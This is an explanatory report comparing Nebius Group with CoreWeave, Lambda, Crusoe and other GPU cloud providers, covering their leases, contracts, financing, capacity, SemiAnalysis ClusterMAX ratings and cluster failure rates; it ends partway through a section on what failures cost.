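# Nebius Group compared with CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and other AI cloud companies

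## What a neocloud is and who the main companies are

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Nvidia makes most of these chips. Nebius Group, based in Amsterdam, is a neocloud. It is most often compared with CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and with Lambda and Crusoe. Start-ups rent from these companies, and so do Microsoft and Meta, which own vast data centres but need more capacity than they have built.

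The term "neocloud" comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. In October 2024, *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, by Dylan Patel and Nishball, defined an AI neocloud as a new breed of cloud provider that focuses on renting out GPUs. Patel, the firm's founder, later said on a podcast that he had once called a provider a "niche cloud" in a meeting and a colleague had pressed him for a sharper label (Scott, 2026, *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*). That account rests on his own memory. The field has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 providers when the 2024 article appeared and 209 a year later (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*).

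Hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also rent out GPUs, but as one of many services. Patel and Nishball point out that hyperscalers can raise money more cheaply than any neocloud, yet charge more for GPUs, because they are used to high margins and their existing customers find it hard to leave. In a talk published as CEOInterviews' *Dylan Patel on NeoClouds*, Patel adds that hyperscalers had designed their networks for reliability and storage traffic, which made them poorly suited to AI training. Converge Digest's *Defining the NeoCloud Era* puts neocloud prices at two to seven times below those of general-purpose clouds, a range too wide to be useful for comparing actual offers.

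Neoclouds differ from data centre landlords and GPU marketplaces. A landlord supplies the building and electricity but no chips. A marketplace matches people who own GPUs with people who want to use them and takes a cut. *The cast* (chrisgmartin, 2026) lists Vast.AI and TensorDock as examples of marketplaces.

| Type of company | Building | GPUs | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Owns or leases | Owns | Many cloud services, GPU rental among them |
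| Data centre landlord | Owns | None | Space and power, on long leases |
| Neocloud | Mostly leases, sometimes owns | Owns | GPU time, with software and support |
| GPU marketplace | None | None | Access to other companies' GPUs |

### From a power contract to a rented GPU

A neocloud starts by securing electricity. Many of the sites that already have a large grid connection belong to former bitcoin miners, who now lease them to AI companies. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) describes one such lease. In October 2025 Nscale, a British neocloud, leased 234 megawatts for ten and a half years from Ionic Digital in Ward County, Texas, and announced that it would install about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs there. That is about 2.25 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and all other power use on the site. At the base rent of $65 per kilowatt a month, the space and power connection for one GPU cost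 about $146 a month, or 20 cents an hour. Nscale pays separately for electricity, taxes, insurance and fitting out the site. By comparison, an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for about $2.65 an hour in May 2026 on a one-year contract.

The site is a modest part of the cost, but it can take a long time to get. Nebius broke ground on its own campus in Independence, Missouri, in May 2026 and expects the first power there in October 2027. Leasing is usually quicker, and CoreWeave has leased essentially all of its data centres. A neocloud can also lease a building that a developer puts up to its requirements, as Nebius did in Vineland, New Jersey. These leases run for 10 to 15 years, while GPU rental contracts run for two to five, so a neocloud that leases will have to fill the same building with new chips and new customers several times.

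The next expense is the servers. Patel and Nishball costed a cluster of 1,024 H100s, a typical size for a young neocloud in 2024, with eight GPUs in each of 128 servers. With Nvidia's standard design, each server cost about $318,000, including its share of the networking. Choosing a cheaper processor, halving the memory and simplifying the network reduced this to $283,000, or roughly $36 million for the cluster before storage. Newer chips cost more. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) notes that one GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation costs more than an average car and uses more energy than a family house.

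The network takes more skill to build than the servers. Developers split the training of a large model across hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly and simultaneously. Each H100 therefore gets its own 400-gigabit-per-second link to a network reserved for this traffic. In Nvidia's reference layout, the first GPU in each of 32 servers connects to one switch, the second GPU in each server connects to another, and so on for all eight GPUs, so that the eight streams leaving a server do not collide. A neocloud can save about a third of the cost of this network by wiring all the GPUs in a rack to a single switch in that rack, but the resulting congestion slows everyone down, which matters a good deal when several customers share the cluster.

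Customers need the right software to get the hardware's full performance. Patel and Nishball report that two Nvidia packages raise the rate at which a GPU sends and receives data on one of those 400-gigabit links from 80 gigabits per second to 391. About 70% of neocloud customers expect Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines, to be working when they log in, and another 20% expect an alternative, Kubernetes. Customers who have to install Slurm themselves lose a day or two while paying for idle GPUs. The neocloud must also isolate customers from one another. SemiAnalysis found that some had not, so one customer could see another's machines on the network.

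A careful operator tests a cluster under heavy load for three to four weeks at the factory, spends about two weeks installing it, and tests it again on site for two or three days before handing it over. Parts still fail after that. Even a top operator with 512 H100s sees a failure about once a week, though restarting the server usually fixes it. Much of what a neocloud sells beyond the chips is finding faults and getting customers running again, and providers differ most in how well they do this.

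### Reserved contracts and on-demand rental

Under a reserved contract, the customer commits to a fixed block of GPUs for a set period and pays whether or not it uses them. Terms start at about a month, but the deals the big neoclouds depend on last for years. Microsoft's agreement with Nebius, signed in September 2025, is worth $17.4 billion over five years. Nebius delivers the capacity at Vineland in nine stages and owes damages if it is late. Neoclouds can borrow against such contracts. In March 2026, CoreWeave raised an $8.5 billion loan for GPUs, backed by a contract with Meta.

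On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop at any time. Interruptible rental is cheaper because the provider can take the GPUs back at short notice, typically when another customer will pay full price. Both suit customers whose needs come in bursts, but they leave the provider with the risk of idle machines. *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* (Stevens, 2026) reports that start-ups such as LlamaIndex, a CoreWeave customer, now give more weight to short-term extra capacity and response times than to chip supply.

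Nebius's March 2026 agreement with Meta has elements of both models. Meta committed to $12 billion of dedicated capacity, and up to $15 billion more depends on how much other capacity Nebius leaves unsold. Nebius can therefore look for better-paying customers first and possibly sell the remainder to Meta.

CoreWeave relies most on reserved contracts with a few very large customers. Nebius has moved in the same direction, and by June 2026 it had signed more than $45 billion of long-term agreements, according to S&P Global (2026). It still seeks smaller customers as well. A price survey by GMagazine (2026) found on-demand prices at Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe, with Nebius the cheapest for an H100, but the site is little known and its survey should be treated with some caution. Lambda has served researchers and small teams the longest, but it too now has a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft.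 Crusoe's largest deals are long leases of whole campuses. None of these four companies depends mainly on quick rental, as RunPod does. According to Hedgehog, RunPod serves 500,000 developers and can start a machine within seconds.

### Where the companies came from

Nebius is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's largest search engine. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 the parent sold its Russian businesses, renamed itself Nebius Group and invested its remaining money in AI infrastructure. Its shares resumed trading on Nasdaq that October. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, runs the company. In an interview that CEOInterviews transcribed, Patel said Nebius has features that many rivals lack because its engineers had worked on web search and self-driving cars. He was answering a question from Nebius, so his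 praise calls for some skepticism, but few other neoclouds began with a large software company's staff.

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and, according to Scott, became a cloud company in 2020. Through mining, it had gained experience running large numbers of machines that use a lot of power. It went public in March 2025, raising $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion.

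Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012, before either of these cloud businesses began. For a decade it sold GPU machines and cloud time to researchers. It has mostly rented space in other companies' data centres, and developers have only recently begun to build data centres for it alone.

Crusoe began in Denver in 2018, powering small data centres at oil wells with natural gas that would otherwise have been wasted. It sold its bitcoin business in 2025. Crusoe is an awkward fit for the neocloud category because it does not rent out GPUs at its best-known site, the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Crusoe built the campus, but Oracle leases the buildings and installs the chips, and Crusoe sold 92.3% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl in 2024. Its neocloud business is a separate service, Crusoe Cloud. Crusoe's totals for power and buildings are therefore not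 directly comparable with Nebius's, even when the units match.

Fluidstack, Nscale and IREN are also important rivals, though younger or smaller. Fluidstack, which began at Oxford University in 2017, runs GPUs and other AI chips for customers such as Anthropic, mostly in leased buildings whose rent Google guarantees. Nscale grew out of the bitcoin miner Arkon Energy, and its main customer is Microsoft. IREN, a bitcoin miner that kept its own sites, now sells AI computing directly to customers including Fluidstack.

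### How the companies measure themselves

Electricity limits how many GPUs a site can hold, so neoclouds state their size in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). At the density of the Ward County site, one gigawatt would supply about 440,000 GPUs. *Contracted power* is capacity for which a company has secured land and a power commitment. *Nebius Group reports 454% revenue growth in Q2 2026* (The Energy Mag, 2026) stresses that this differs from working computing capacity. *Connected* or *active power* refers to data centres that are built or running, though companies define the terms slightly differently.

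A company's contracted power can be many times its active power. Nebius ended 2025 with about 170 MW of active power, according to Parameter's *Nebius (NBIS) Stock* (2026). On a May 2026 call transcribed by MarketBeat (2026), Volozh said the company had reported more than 2 GW of contracted power the previous quarter. That was about twelve times its active power at the end of 2025. Three months after that report, the contracted figure had passed 3.5 GW. The ratio also changes as sites open. CoreWeave had about a fifth of its contracted power running in the third quarter of 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025) and about two-fifths by June 2026, based on figures in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* (2026).

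*Annualized run-rate revenue* (ARR) is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Nebius took in $399.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, an average of $133 million a month, and reported an ARR of $1.92 billion at the end of the quarter, which implies $160 million for the final month (Converge Digest, *Nebius targets 4 GW of AI infrastructure capacity*, 2026). When a company grows this fast, its ARR is well above the revenue it reports. Nebius (2025) set a target of $7–9 billion in ARR by the end of 2026. Analysts' estimates collected by S&P Global in June put revenue for the whole of that year at $3.4 billion, and the two figures could both be right because the ARR target depends only on the final month.

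*Backlog* is revenue that customers have contracted for but the provider has not yet earned. Under the definition in CoreWeave's results (Business Wire, 2025), all of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the service and keeping it available. CoreWeave's backlog was $55.6 billion in September 2025, about forty times that quarter's revenue, so most of it depended on data centres that were not yet in service.

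*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. Nebius spent about $2.5 billion on these in the first quarter of 2026, more than six times its revenue. Some customers fund part of such spending through a *prepayment*, which is money paid before the capacity exists. According to investor commentary on Webull that cites Nebius's letter to shareholders, 70% of the company's second-quarter deals included a prepayment, often worth 50–60% of the related capital expenditure. Nebius cannot count that money as revenue until it provides the service.

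*Depreciation* spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it. Suppose a GPU costs $36,000, including its share of the server and network. A company that assumes a four-year life charges $9,000 a year against its profits, and one that assumes six years charges $6,000. Both have spent the same cash, but the second company reports $3,000 more profit per GPU in each of the first four years.

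## What company accounts and contracts show about capacity, customers and financing

Nebius and CoreWeave publish results every quarter, most recently for the three months to September 2026. Auditors normally check only annual accounts, and Nebius (2026) labels its third-quarter figures unaudited. Public information on Lambda and Crusoe comes mostly from deal announcements and press reports. In the table, Nebius's figures come mainly from *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian-language report on the company's results. CoreWeave's come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) and *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A dash means no reliable comparable figure is available.

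| | Nebius | CoreWeave | Lambda | Crusoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $980.8 million | $3.66 billion | – | – |
| Contracted power | 4 GW | Over 4.6 GW | – | – |
| Active power | About 170 MW (end of 2025) | Over 1.7 GW | – | – |
| Backlog, September 2026 | $38.7 billion | $132.5 billion | – | – |
| Largest known customers | Microsoft, Meta | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oracle, on behalf of OpenAI |
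| Planned capital expenditure | About $27 billion in 2026, $40–45 billion in 2027 | $37–39 billion in 2026 | – | – |
| Main sources of capital | Prepayments, convertible debt, share sales | Loans secured on chips and contracts, bonds, prepayments | Private investors, chip leasebacks | Private investors, project joint ventures |
| Shares | Nasdaq | Nasdaq | No listing confirmed | No listing confirmed |
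| Type of evidence | Unaudited company statements; press figure for active power | Unaudited company statements | Announcements and press reports | Announcements and press reports |

### Nebius's third quarter

Nebius's revenue was nearly seven times that of a year earlier, but about $325 million of it, a third of the total, was non-recurring revenue from what Nebius calls its "asset-light" model. The term generally describes deals in which a customer or partner pays for the hardware and the cloud company contributes designs, software or staff. Such deals tie up little of the cloud company's money but give it no extra chips to rent out later. Without the $325 million, Nebius's revenue was about $656 million, 13% more than in the second quarter, assuming the second quarter included nothing similar. CoreWeave's revenue, already much larger, grew 42% over the same three months.

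The one-off revenue also makes Nebius's ARR hard to interpret. The company reported $6.4 billion for September, which implies revenue of $533 million that month. If all of that had been recurring, July and August together would have brought in only about $123 million, even though revenue averaged $194 million a month in the second quarter. Most of the one-off revenue therefore probably fell in September and was included in the ARR, unless Nebius calculates the measure differently.

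Nebius expects 2026 revenue to be at the low end of its $3.0–3.4 billion range. That leaves a little over $1 billion for the fourth quarter, or about $350 million a month, which is well short of $533 million. Nebius also now expects to reach an ARR of $7 billion, the bottom of its original target range, by February 2027 instead of December 2026.

Nebius had an operating profit of $50.4 million and a net loss of $37.5 million for the quarter, according to a report on the results by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Its nine-month net profit was $393.3 million, but that includes a gain of $780.6 million from revaluing its stakes in other companies. Without that gain, Nebius would have lost about $387 million over the nine months.

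Capital expenditure was $7.3 billion in the quarter, more than seven times revenue. Nebius had planned to spend $20–25 billion in 2026 and now expects to spend about $27 billion, including more than $11 billion in the last three months of the year. For 2027, it forecasts revenue of $12–13 billion, about four times this year's, and says it will break even before tax in the fourth quarter. To meet these targets, it has to bring a very large amount of equipment into service on time.

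### How much of the capacity exists

Nebius had contracts for 4 GW of power in November 2026 and aims for 5 GW by the end of the year. Its progress in turning those contracts into working data centres is harder to follow. On its November 2025 earnings call, Nebius set a target of 800 MW to 1 GW of connected power by the end of 2026, roughly five times what it had running at the end of 2025. Four more sites began earning revenue in the third quarter, according to ServerNews. The company plans to add more than 1 GW of computing capacity in 2027.

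CoreWeave has about 37% of its contracted power running. In the third quarter it signed contracts for more than 900 MW and switched on about 200 MW. At about 200 MW a quarter, it would need more than three years to switch on the remaining 2.9 GW. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted total is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, and CoreWeave has not disclosed how much of that is running.

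Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave raised its 2026 forecasts for revenue, profit and capital expenditure but left its forecast for active power at year-end at just over 1.85 GW. The extra revenue therefore comes from higher prices and a different mix of contracts rather than more data centres. Part of it could disappear if GPUs become easier to get.

CoreWeave and Nebius have both sold far more than they can yet deliver. CoreWeave's backlog is about 36 times its quarterly revenue. Nebius's is about 39 times, or 59 times excluding the non-recurring $325 million of revenue. CoreWeave's backlog grew by $28.5 billion in the quarter and Nebius's by only $1.2 billion, although Nebius reports signing more than $12 billion of contracts since the quarter began. Allowing for revenue earned during the quarter, no more than about $2.2 billion of new business seems to have entered Nebius's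 September backlog. Nebius probably signed most of the rest in October and November, or on terms that exclude it from the backlog.

### Who the customers are

Microsoft and Meta account for most of what Nebius has sold. The Microsoft contract is worth $17.4 billion and can rise to $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes additional capacity. Nebius announced its first Meta contract, worth about $3 billion over five years, in November 2025 (Nebius, 2025). The second Meta agreement, from March 2026, is worth up to $27 billion, but only $12 billion of that is firm.

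The firm parts of the three contracts total about $32.4 billion. Nebius has already earned some of that, so Microsoft and Meta probably make up around four-fifths of its $38.7 billion backlog, with other customers making up the rest. This estimate uses announced contract values because Nebius's headline figures do not break the backlog down by customer.

The share may be falling. 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026) reports that Nebius signed four contracts in the second quarter with an average value of more than $1 billion. Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, all established software companies, have since signed their first multi-year agreements with Nebius. These customers are useful because their needs do not depend on one company's plans for training large models. But Nebius would need many contracts of that size to offset Microsoft and Meta.

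CoreWeave started out even more dependent on one buyer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to its 2025 prospectus. By the end of September 2025, CoreWeave had also announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. Together, these would make up a little over a quarter of its present $132.5 billion backlog, so much of the backlog comes from later deals or other customers. On this evidence, CoreWeave relies less heavily on a few customers than Nebius does. But OpenAI poses a different kind of risk from Microsoft or Meta, because it has to raise much of the money it spends on computing from investors, while the other two can pay from the profits of large existing businesses.

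Lambda's best-known large customer is Microsoft, and Nvidia also rents GPUs from Lambda. At Crusoe's Abilene campus, Oracle would still owe rent under its lease if OpenAI needed less capacity, which gives the buildings' owners some protection. Measuring how much Lambda and Crusoe depend on these customers would require a breakdown of each company's revenue.

Several AI cloud companies share the same customers. Microsoft rents from Nebius, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, and Meta rents from Nebius and CoreWeave. Having both as customers spreads a neocloud's risk a little, but if Microsoft decided to build more of its own data centres, it would hurt several neoclouds at once, probably when their contracts came up for renewal.

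### How the companies raise the money

AI cloud companies pay for chips months before the chips earn any revenue, and they have found quite different funders to cover the gap.

Customer prepayments on Nebius's large deals rose from 50–60% of the related capital expenditure in the second quarter to more than 100% on its third-quarter contracts, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). The article also says that more than 90% of those contracts, by value, included some prepayment. ServerNews says the 100% figure applies to agreements that met certain criteria, so it may not describe every contract from the quarter.

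A prepayment can exceed the cost of the equipment because the contract is worth more. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million and a customer agrees to pay $200 million to use it for several years. If the customer pays $105 million in advance, Nebius can buy the whole cluster without borrowing. The customer then bears the risk that Nebius fails before delivering, and Nebius owes years of service for money it has already spent. Nebius will report $200 million of revenue over the contract but collect only $95 million more in cash, from which it must pay for electricity, staff and rent.

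Nebius's liabilities for services that customers have paid for but not yet received grew by $7.83 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company expects about $10 billion of prepayments for the whole year and $17–20 billion in 2027. 金融界 reports that prepayments and loans backed by contracts with investment-grade customers (those that rating agencies consider likely to repay) should cover 75–85% of capital expenditure in 2027. On those figures, Nebius needs roughly $13–18 billion of such loans and another $6–11 billion from its own cash or from new debt and shares. It had $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September.

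CoreWeave has started to rely on its customers in the same way. It expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, including more than $3 billion related to equipment that is already running. In the third quarter, advance payments added $2.13 billion to its cash, more than the $1.98 billion its operations generated overall. The company spent $9.44 billion on equipment that quarter and had to get the remaining $7.47 billion from other sources.

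**Convertible debt and shares.** A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Lenders accept lower interest because they can profit if the share price rises. If they convert, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company; otherwise, the company has to repay the loan in cash. Nebius has used convertibles heavily. In the third quarter it spent $49.5 million to persuade some holders to convert early, which reduced its debt but meant issuing more shares. Its long-term debt was still $14.0 billion at the end of September.

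Companies do not have to repay money they raise by selling new shares. In November 2025, Nebius announced a programme to sell shares on the market from time to time. gmt8press' *NVIDIA and Nebius have reached a partnership* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Nebius's main chip supplier, invested $2 billion in the company in March 2026. CoreWeave raised about $4.2 billion from convertibles in the third quarter of 2026 and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million shares.

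CoreWeave made loans secured on GPUs and customer contracts common. It typically places a group of GPUs and the customer contract for them in a subsidiary, which borrows to pay for the GPUs. The customer's payments go first towards the subsidiary's running costs and the loan, and CoreWeave receives what is left. If the customer stops paying, lenders can seize the GPUs, but they then have to find another renter or buyer. Lenders therefore look closely at who the customer is and try to get their money back before the contract ends.

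Most of CoreWeave's debt is also recourse debt ($41.6 billion of $46.9 billion), which means lenders can make claims on the parent company if the assets securing a loan are not worth enough to cover it. A failed customer contract would therefore be a problem for the whole company, not just one subsidiary. During the quarter, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter customer contracts, which may leave lenders more exposed to what the chips can earn from a second customer.

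Dina reports that CoreWeave plans another contract-backed loan and expects it to receive an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that at current yields the parent would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027, because such debt costs about twice as much. That makes the company's growth depend even more on customers who can make large prepayments or have a good credit rating.

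Crusoe has moved most of the cost of its Abilene campus off its own books by putting the site in a joint venture majority-owned by Blue Owl. Oracle's rent repays Blue Owl and the lenders who funded the buildings, and they would lose far more than Crusoe if Oracle stopped paying. Crusoe gives up most of the long-term income but can use its own capital to start the next campus. Oracle takes the risk on the chips, which lose value much faster than buildings do.

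**Chip leasebacks.** In a leaseback, a company that has sold equipment rents it from the buyer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to rent back about 18,000 of its GPUs from Lambda for $1.5 billion. The deal gives Lambda a customer with excellent credit and income it can borrow against. Lambda still owns the GPUs, so it bears the risk that they will be worth little when the lease ends. The deal also means that some of the demand for Lambda's chips comes from Nvidia, which sold them.

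Fluidstack is too young for many landlords and banks to trust it with a lease of ten years or more, so it has relied on a guarantee from Google. In August 2025, Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a New York State site owned by the bitcoin miner TeraWulf. TeraWulf could then borrow to build the data centre, because its lenders could turn to Google if Fluidstack failed to pay. Google spends nothing unless that happens, and it received rights to buy shares that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf. Fluidstack gets a building that its own finances could not have secured, but it depends on Google's willingness to do the same again.

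### Late capacity at Vineland

Almost all these arrangements depend on the data centre opening on schedule. Nebius's site in Vineland, New Jersey, where it is supposed to fulfil the Microsoft contract, has not opened on schedule. Nebius leases the site from the developer DataOne, which planned to generate electricity there instead of waiting for a large enough grid connection. On-site generation can save years, but the generators need environmental permits. DataOne installed some without them and was fined $1.07 million.

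Nebius now expects to deliver the remaining Microsoft capacity in the second quarter of 2027. DataOne's fine is tiny compared with the cost of that delay. At full delivery, the $17.4 billion contract would bring in about $9.5 million a day, so the fine equals less than three hours of revenue. Only part of the capacity is late, but if a third of the total is missing, each quarter of delay postpones about $290 million in revenue. Nebius also owes Microsoft damages for late delivery, and if the GPUs arrive before the building is ready, it will have paid for equipment that earns nothing in the meantime.

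Nebius's management says that the customer contracts affected by its delays remain in force, according to ServerNews. Contracts for this kind of capacity commonly let the buyer cancel whatever is late beyond an agreed point, so a further delay could lead to cancellations. Further delay is quite possible because residents filed a lawsuit over the site in December 2026. Nebius has limited control over the outcome, since the power plant at issue belongs to DataOne.

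## What hands-on tests show about quality: the ClusterMAX ratings

Company accounts show how much computing capacity a neocloud has sold, but very little about how well it works for customers. The most detailed public evidence of quality comes from ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, published in March 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. ClusterMAX covers managed clusters, which are groups of GPU servers that the provider sets up and maintains, so Crusoe's rating does not directly reflect the quality of the data centres it builds for other companies.

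### How the tests work

SemiAnalysis assesses providers on ten criteria: security, ease of starting and expanding a cluster, job-scheduling software, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Some have little to do with technical quality. Under partnerships, for instance, SemiAnalysis considers whether Nvidia or its rival AMD has invested in the provider.

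In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, Nanos and colleagues rate each provider against its peers rather than a fixed standard, so a company can lose a tier because others improved. Platinum providers are the best available and can charge more than their competitors. Gold providers have small gaps, while the gaps at Silver providers are large enough to put some customers off. Bronze is the lowest tier that SemiAnalysis recommends to anyone.

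In the November 2025 round, SemiAnalysis tested a cluster for about five days and drew on interviews with more than 140 customers. In one test, the testers download a 22-gigabyte package of software that AI developers commonly use. CoreWeave keeps a copy close to its servers and delivered it in under 10 seconds. Nebius and Oracle took 45–60 seconds, and many Bronze providers took more than four minutes. Another test times how long a mid-sized language model takes to load from storage into a GPU's memory. The median was about 12 seconds, and a much slower result means jobs will restart slowly after a failure. The testers also run a training job across several servers to see whether it reaches the expected speed, which it won't if the provider has set up the network badly.

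A minute's wait for a download hardly matters to a customer who rents for three years, but SemiAnalysis treats it as a sign of how carefully the provider has set up its systems. SemiAnalysis expects a provider that fails the basic tests to also fail at training runs lasting weeks. This is a reasonable inference, though a five-day test is too short to confirm it.

The 2026 tests were more demanding. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes an audit that takes minutes, performance tests that take hours, and reliability tests that take days and include simulated hardware failures. The full set needs at least four servers.

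### The results

| | March 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Gold | Platinum |
| Lambda | Silver | Silver | Silver |
| Crusoe | Gold | Gold | Bronze |

In the first round, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) placed only CoreWeave in Platinum. Two days later, Crusoe (2025) announced that it had been rated Gold. The March ratings for Nebius and Lambda come from Hedgehog, which labels its list as the second round, although the list puts Google Cloud in Bronze, where it was in the first round.

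*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers, tracked 323 and drew on interviews with well over 200 users. It gave medals (Bronze or better) to only 19 providers, compared with 37 in November 2025. SemiAnalysis tested just 25 providers extensively, so some reviews are based on less testing than others.

Nebius joined CoreWeave in the Platinum tier largely because it can now charge more than its rivals. SemiAnalysis still considers CoreWeave the technical leader. Customers' willingness to pay more is some evidence of quality, but SemiAnalysis also describes a market with no spare GPUs, so part of the premium may come simply from having GPUs to rent.

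The published summary gives only a general explanation for Crusoe's fall: SemiAnalysis raised its standards, and many companies dropped. Nanos, Nishball and Patel had warned in *Crusoe*, the previous year's review, that the company risked a downgrade because many of its best engineers were leaving and its cloud division had too many middle managers, which slowed new releases. They also found that the login machine lacked basic tools such as Python and a text editor, that shared storage disconnected at random, and that the scheduling service was "basically unusable" for a lab with more than about ten researchers. At a site in Iceland, Crusoe had to clean 20,000 fibre-optic connectors after dust and debris, which some users blamed on volcanic ash, disrupted the network.

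Crusoe nevertheless kept its Gold rating in that round, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's definition of Gold as strong performance with small gaps. Its two-tier drop in 2026 may reflect an overly generous 2025 rating as much as any later decline. Crusoe's Bronze rating still places it among the 19 providers that received medals.

### Bare machines and virtual machines

CoreWeave rents out bare machines, which run the customer's software directly. Nebius rents out virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, even to customers who take all eight GPUs in a server. Virtual machines are quicker to create and remove because the provider does not have to change the server's underlying operating system between customers.

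This difference affects what each company can sell. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Nebius*, describe on-demand and interruptible rental as one of the company's main strengths. Nebius's storage design cut the start-up time for some of these workloads from over 10 minutes to two or three. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *CoreWeave*, found that CoreWeave offered no on-demand rental in November 2025 and rarely accepted short contracts. This matters little to a lab that reserves thousands of GPUs for years, but a start-up that needs 64 GPUs for a weekend has to go elsewhere.

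Nebius gives customers' virtual machines direct access to the GPUs and the network that links them, which avoids most of the slowdown that engineers often expect from virtualization. SemiAnalysis's initial tests supported Nebius's claim that its virtual machines match the speed of bare-metal servers. Nebius also provides bare-metal servers to very large customers who insist on them.

CoreWeave has to keep customers apart without virtual machines, so it gives each server a separate processor that controls network access. When a server passes from one customer to another, CoreWeave restarts it from a clean copy of the software. SemiAnalysis considered CoreWeave's security the closest to a hyperscaler's, though some expert users complained that the restrictions blocked tools they needed to measure performance.

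Nebius and CoreWeave both run Slurm, the job-scheduling program, on top of Kubernetes. Nebius develops its version, Soperator, in the open, so anyone can read the code and see what the company plans to add. Other providers can use it, and FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam does. CoreWeave built a version called SUNK and has licensed it to some customers for use on other clouds. Soperator's open code should make it somewhat easier for Nebius customers to switch providers, since they can run the same scheduler elsewhere.

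### How often clusters fail

A large training job usually stops when a single server fails. To compare clusters of different sizes, engineers multiply the number of GPUs by the hours they ran and divide by the number of failures. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* gives a hypothetical example of 1,024 GPUs running for 336 hours with 13 failures:

1,024 × 336 ÷ 13 ≈ 26,500 GPU-hours per failure

Dividing that by 1,024 gives about 26 hours between failures for the whole cluster. The table compares this with other figures that SemiAnalysis and Nebius have published.

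| Cluster | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's hypothetical example, 1,024 GPUs | 26,500 | 26 hours |
| Meta's training of Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 50,000 | 3 hours |
| Troubled clusters of 1,000–2,000 GPUs, five or more failures a day | Under 10,000 | Under 5 hours |
| A Nebius customer's 3,000 GPUs, average | 99,000 | 33 hours |
| The same 3,000 GPUs, peak | 169,800 | 56.6 hours |

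Meta's GPUs were almost twice as reliable as those in Nebius's example, but Meta's cluster failed about eight times as often because it was much larger. The troubled clusters belonged to customers of Gold and Silver providers, so even customers of highly rated providers can have problems.

SemiAnalysis accepted the hypothetical example as a reasonably good result but objected to the 169,800 figure at the top of Nebius's article, which it read as one uninterrupted run. Picking the longest run makes any cluster look more reliable than it is, because failures are irregularly spaced. If failures came at random and 33 hours apart on average, about 18% of the gaps would last longer than 56.6 hours. A fair measure counts every failure over a period chosen in advance.

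Further down, Nebius gives the 33-hour average between failures, which is more useful and still impressive. That is 99,000 GPU-hours per failure, nearly four times the hypothetical figure and twice Meta's. But the average covers several weeks at one unnamed customer that Nebius chose to write about.

In the 2026 round, SemiAnalysis also tested recovery by deliberately causing a fault in a rack of Nvidia chips at Nebius. According to Scott, the system flagged the problem at once and restored the server without human help in 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type that SemiAnalysis tested needed manual work. An earlier simulated failure at another provider, Ori, had triggered no alert or replacement in 18 hours.

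Eight hours and 40 minutes is still a long wait for a customer without a spare server, though one with a spare might lose only minutes. Nebius reports an average recovery time of 12 minutes across most of its clusters, but that figure covers replacing a broken server with a spare, while the test seems to have measured how long the faulty server took to return. The result shows that Nebius's automation can work on complicated new hardware, but one fault is little evidence of how consistently it does so.

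### What failures cost

Two clusters with the same hourly price can cost quite different amounts per hour of useful work. Training jobs save their progress at intervals as checkpoints. After a failure, the customer pays for the time it takes to notice the problem, restart the job and redo the work done since the last checkpoint.

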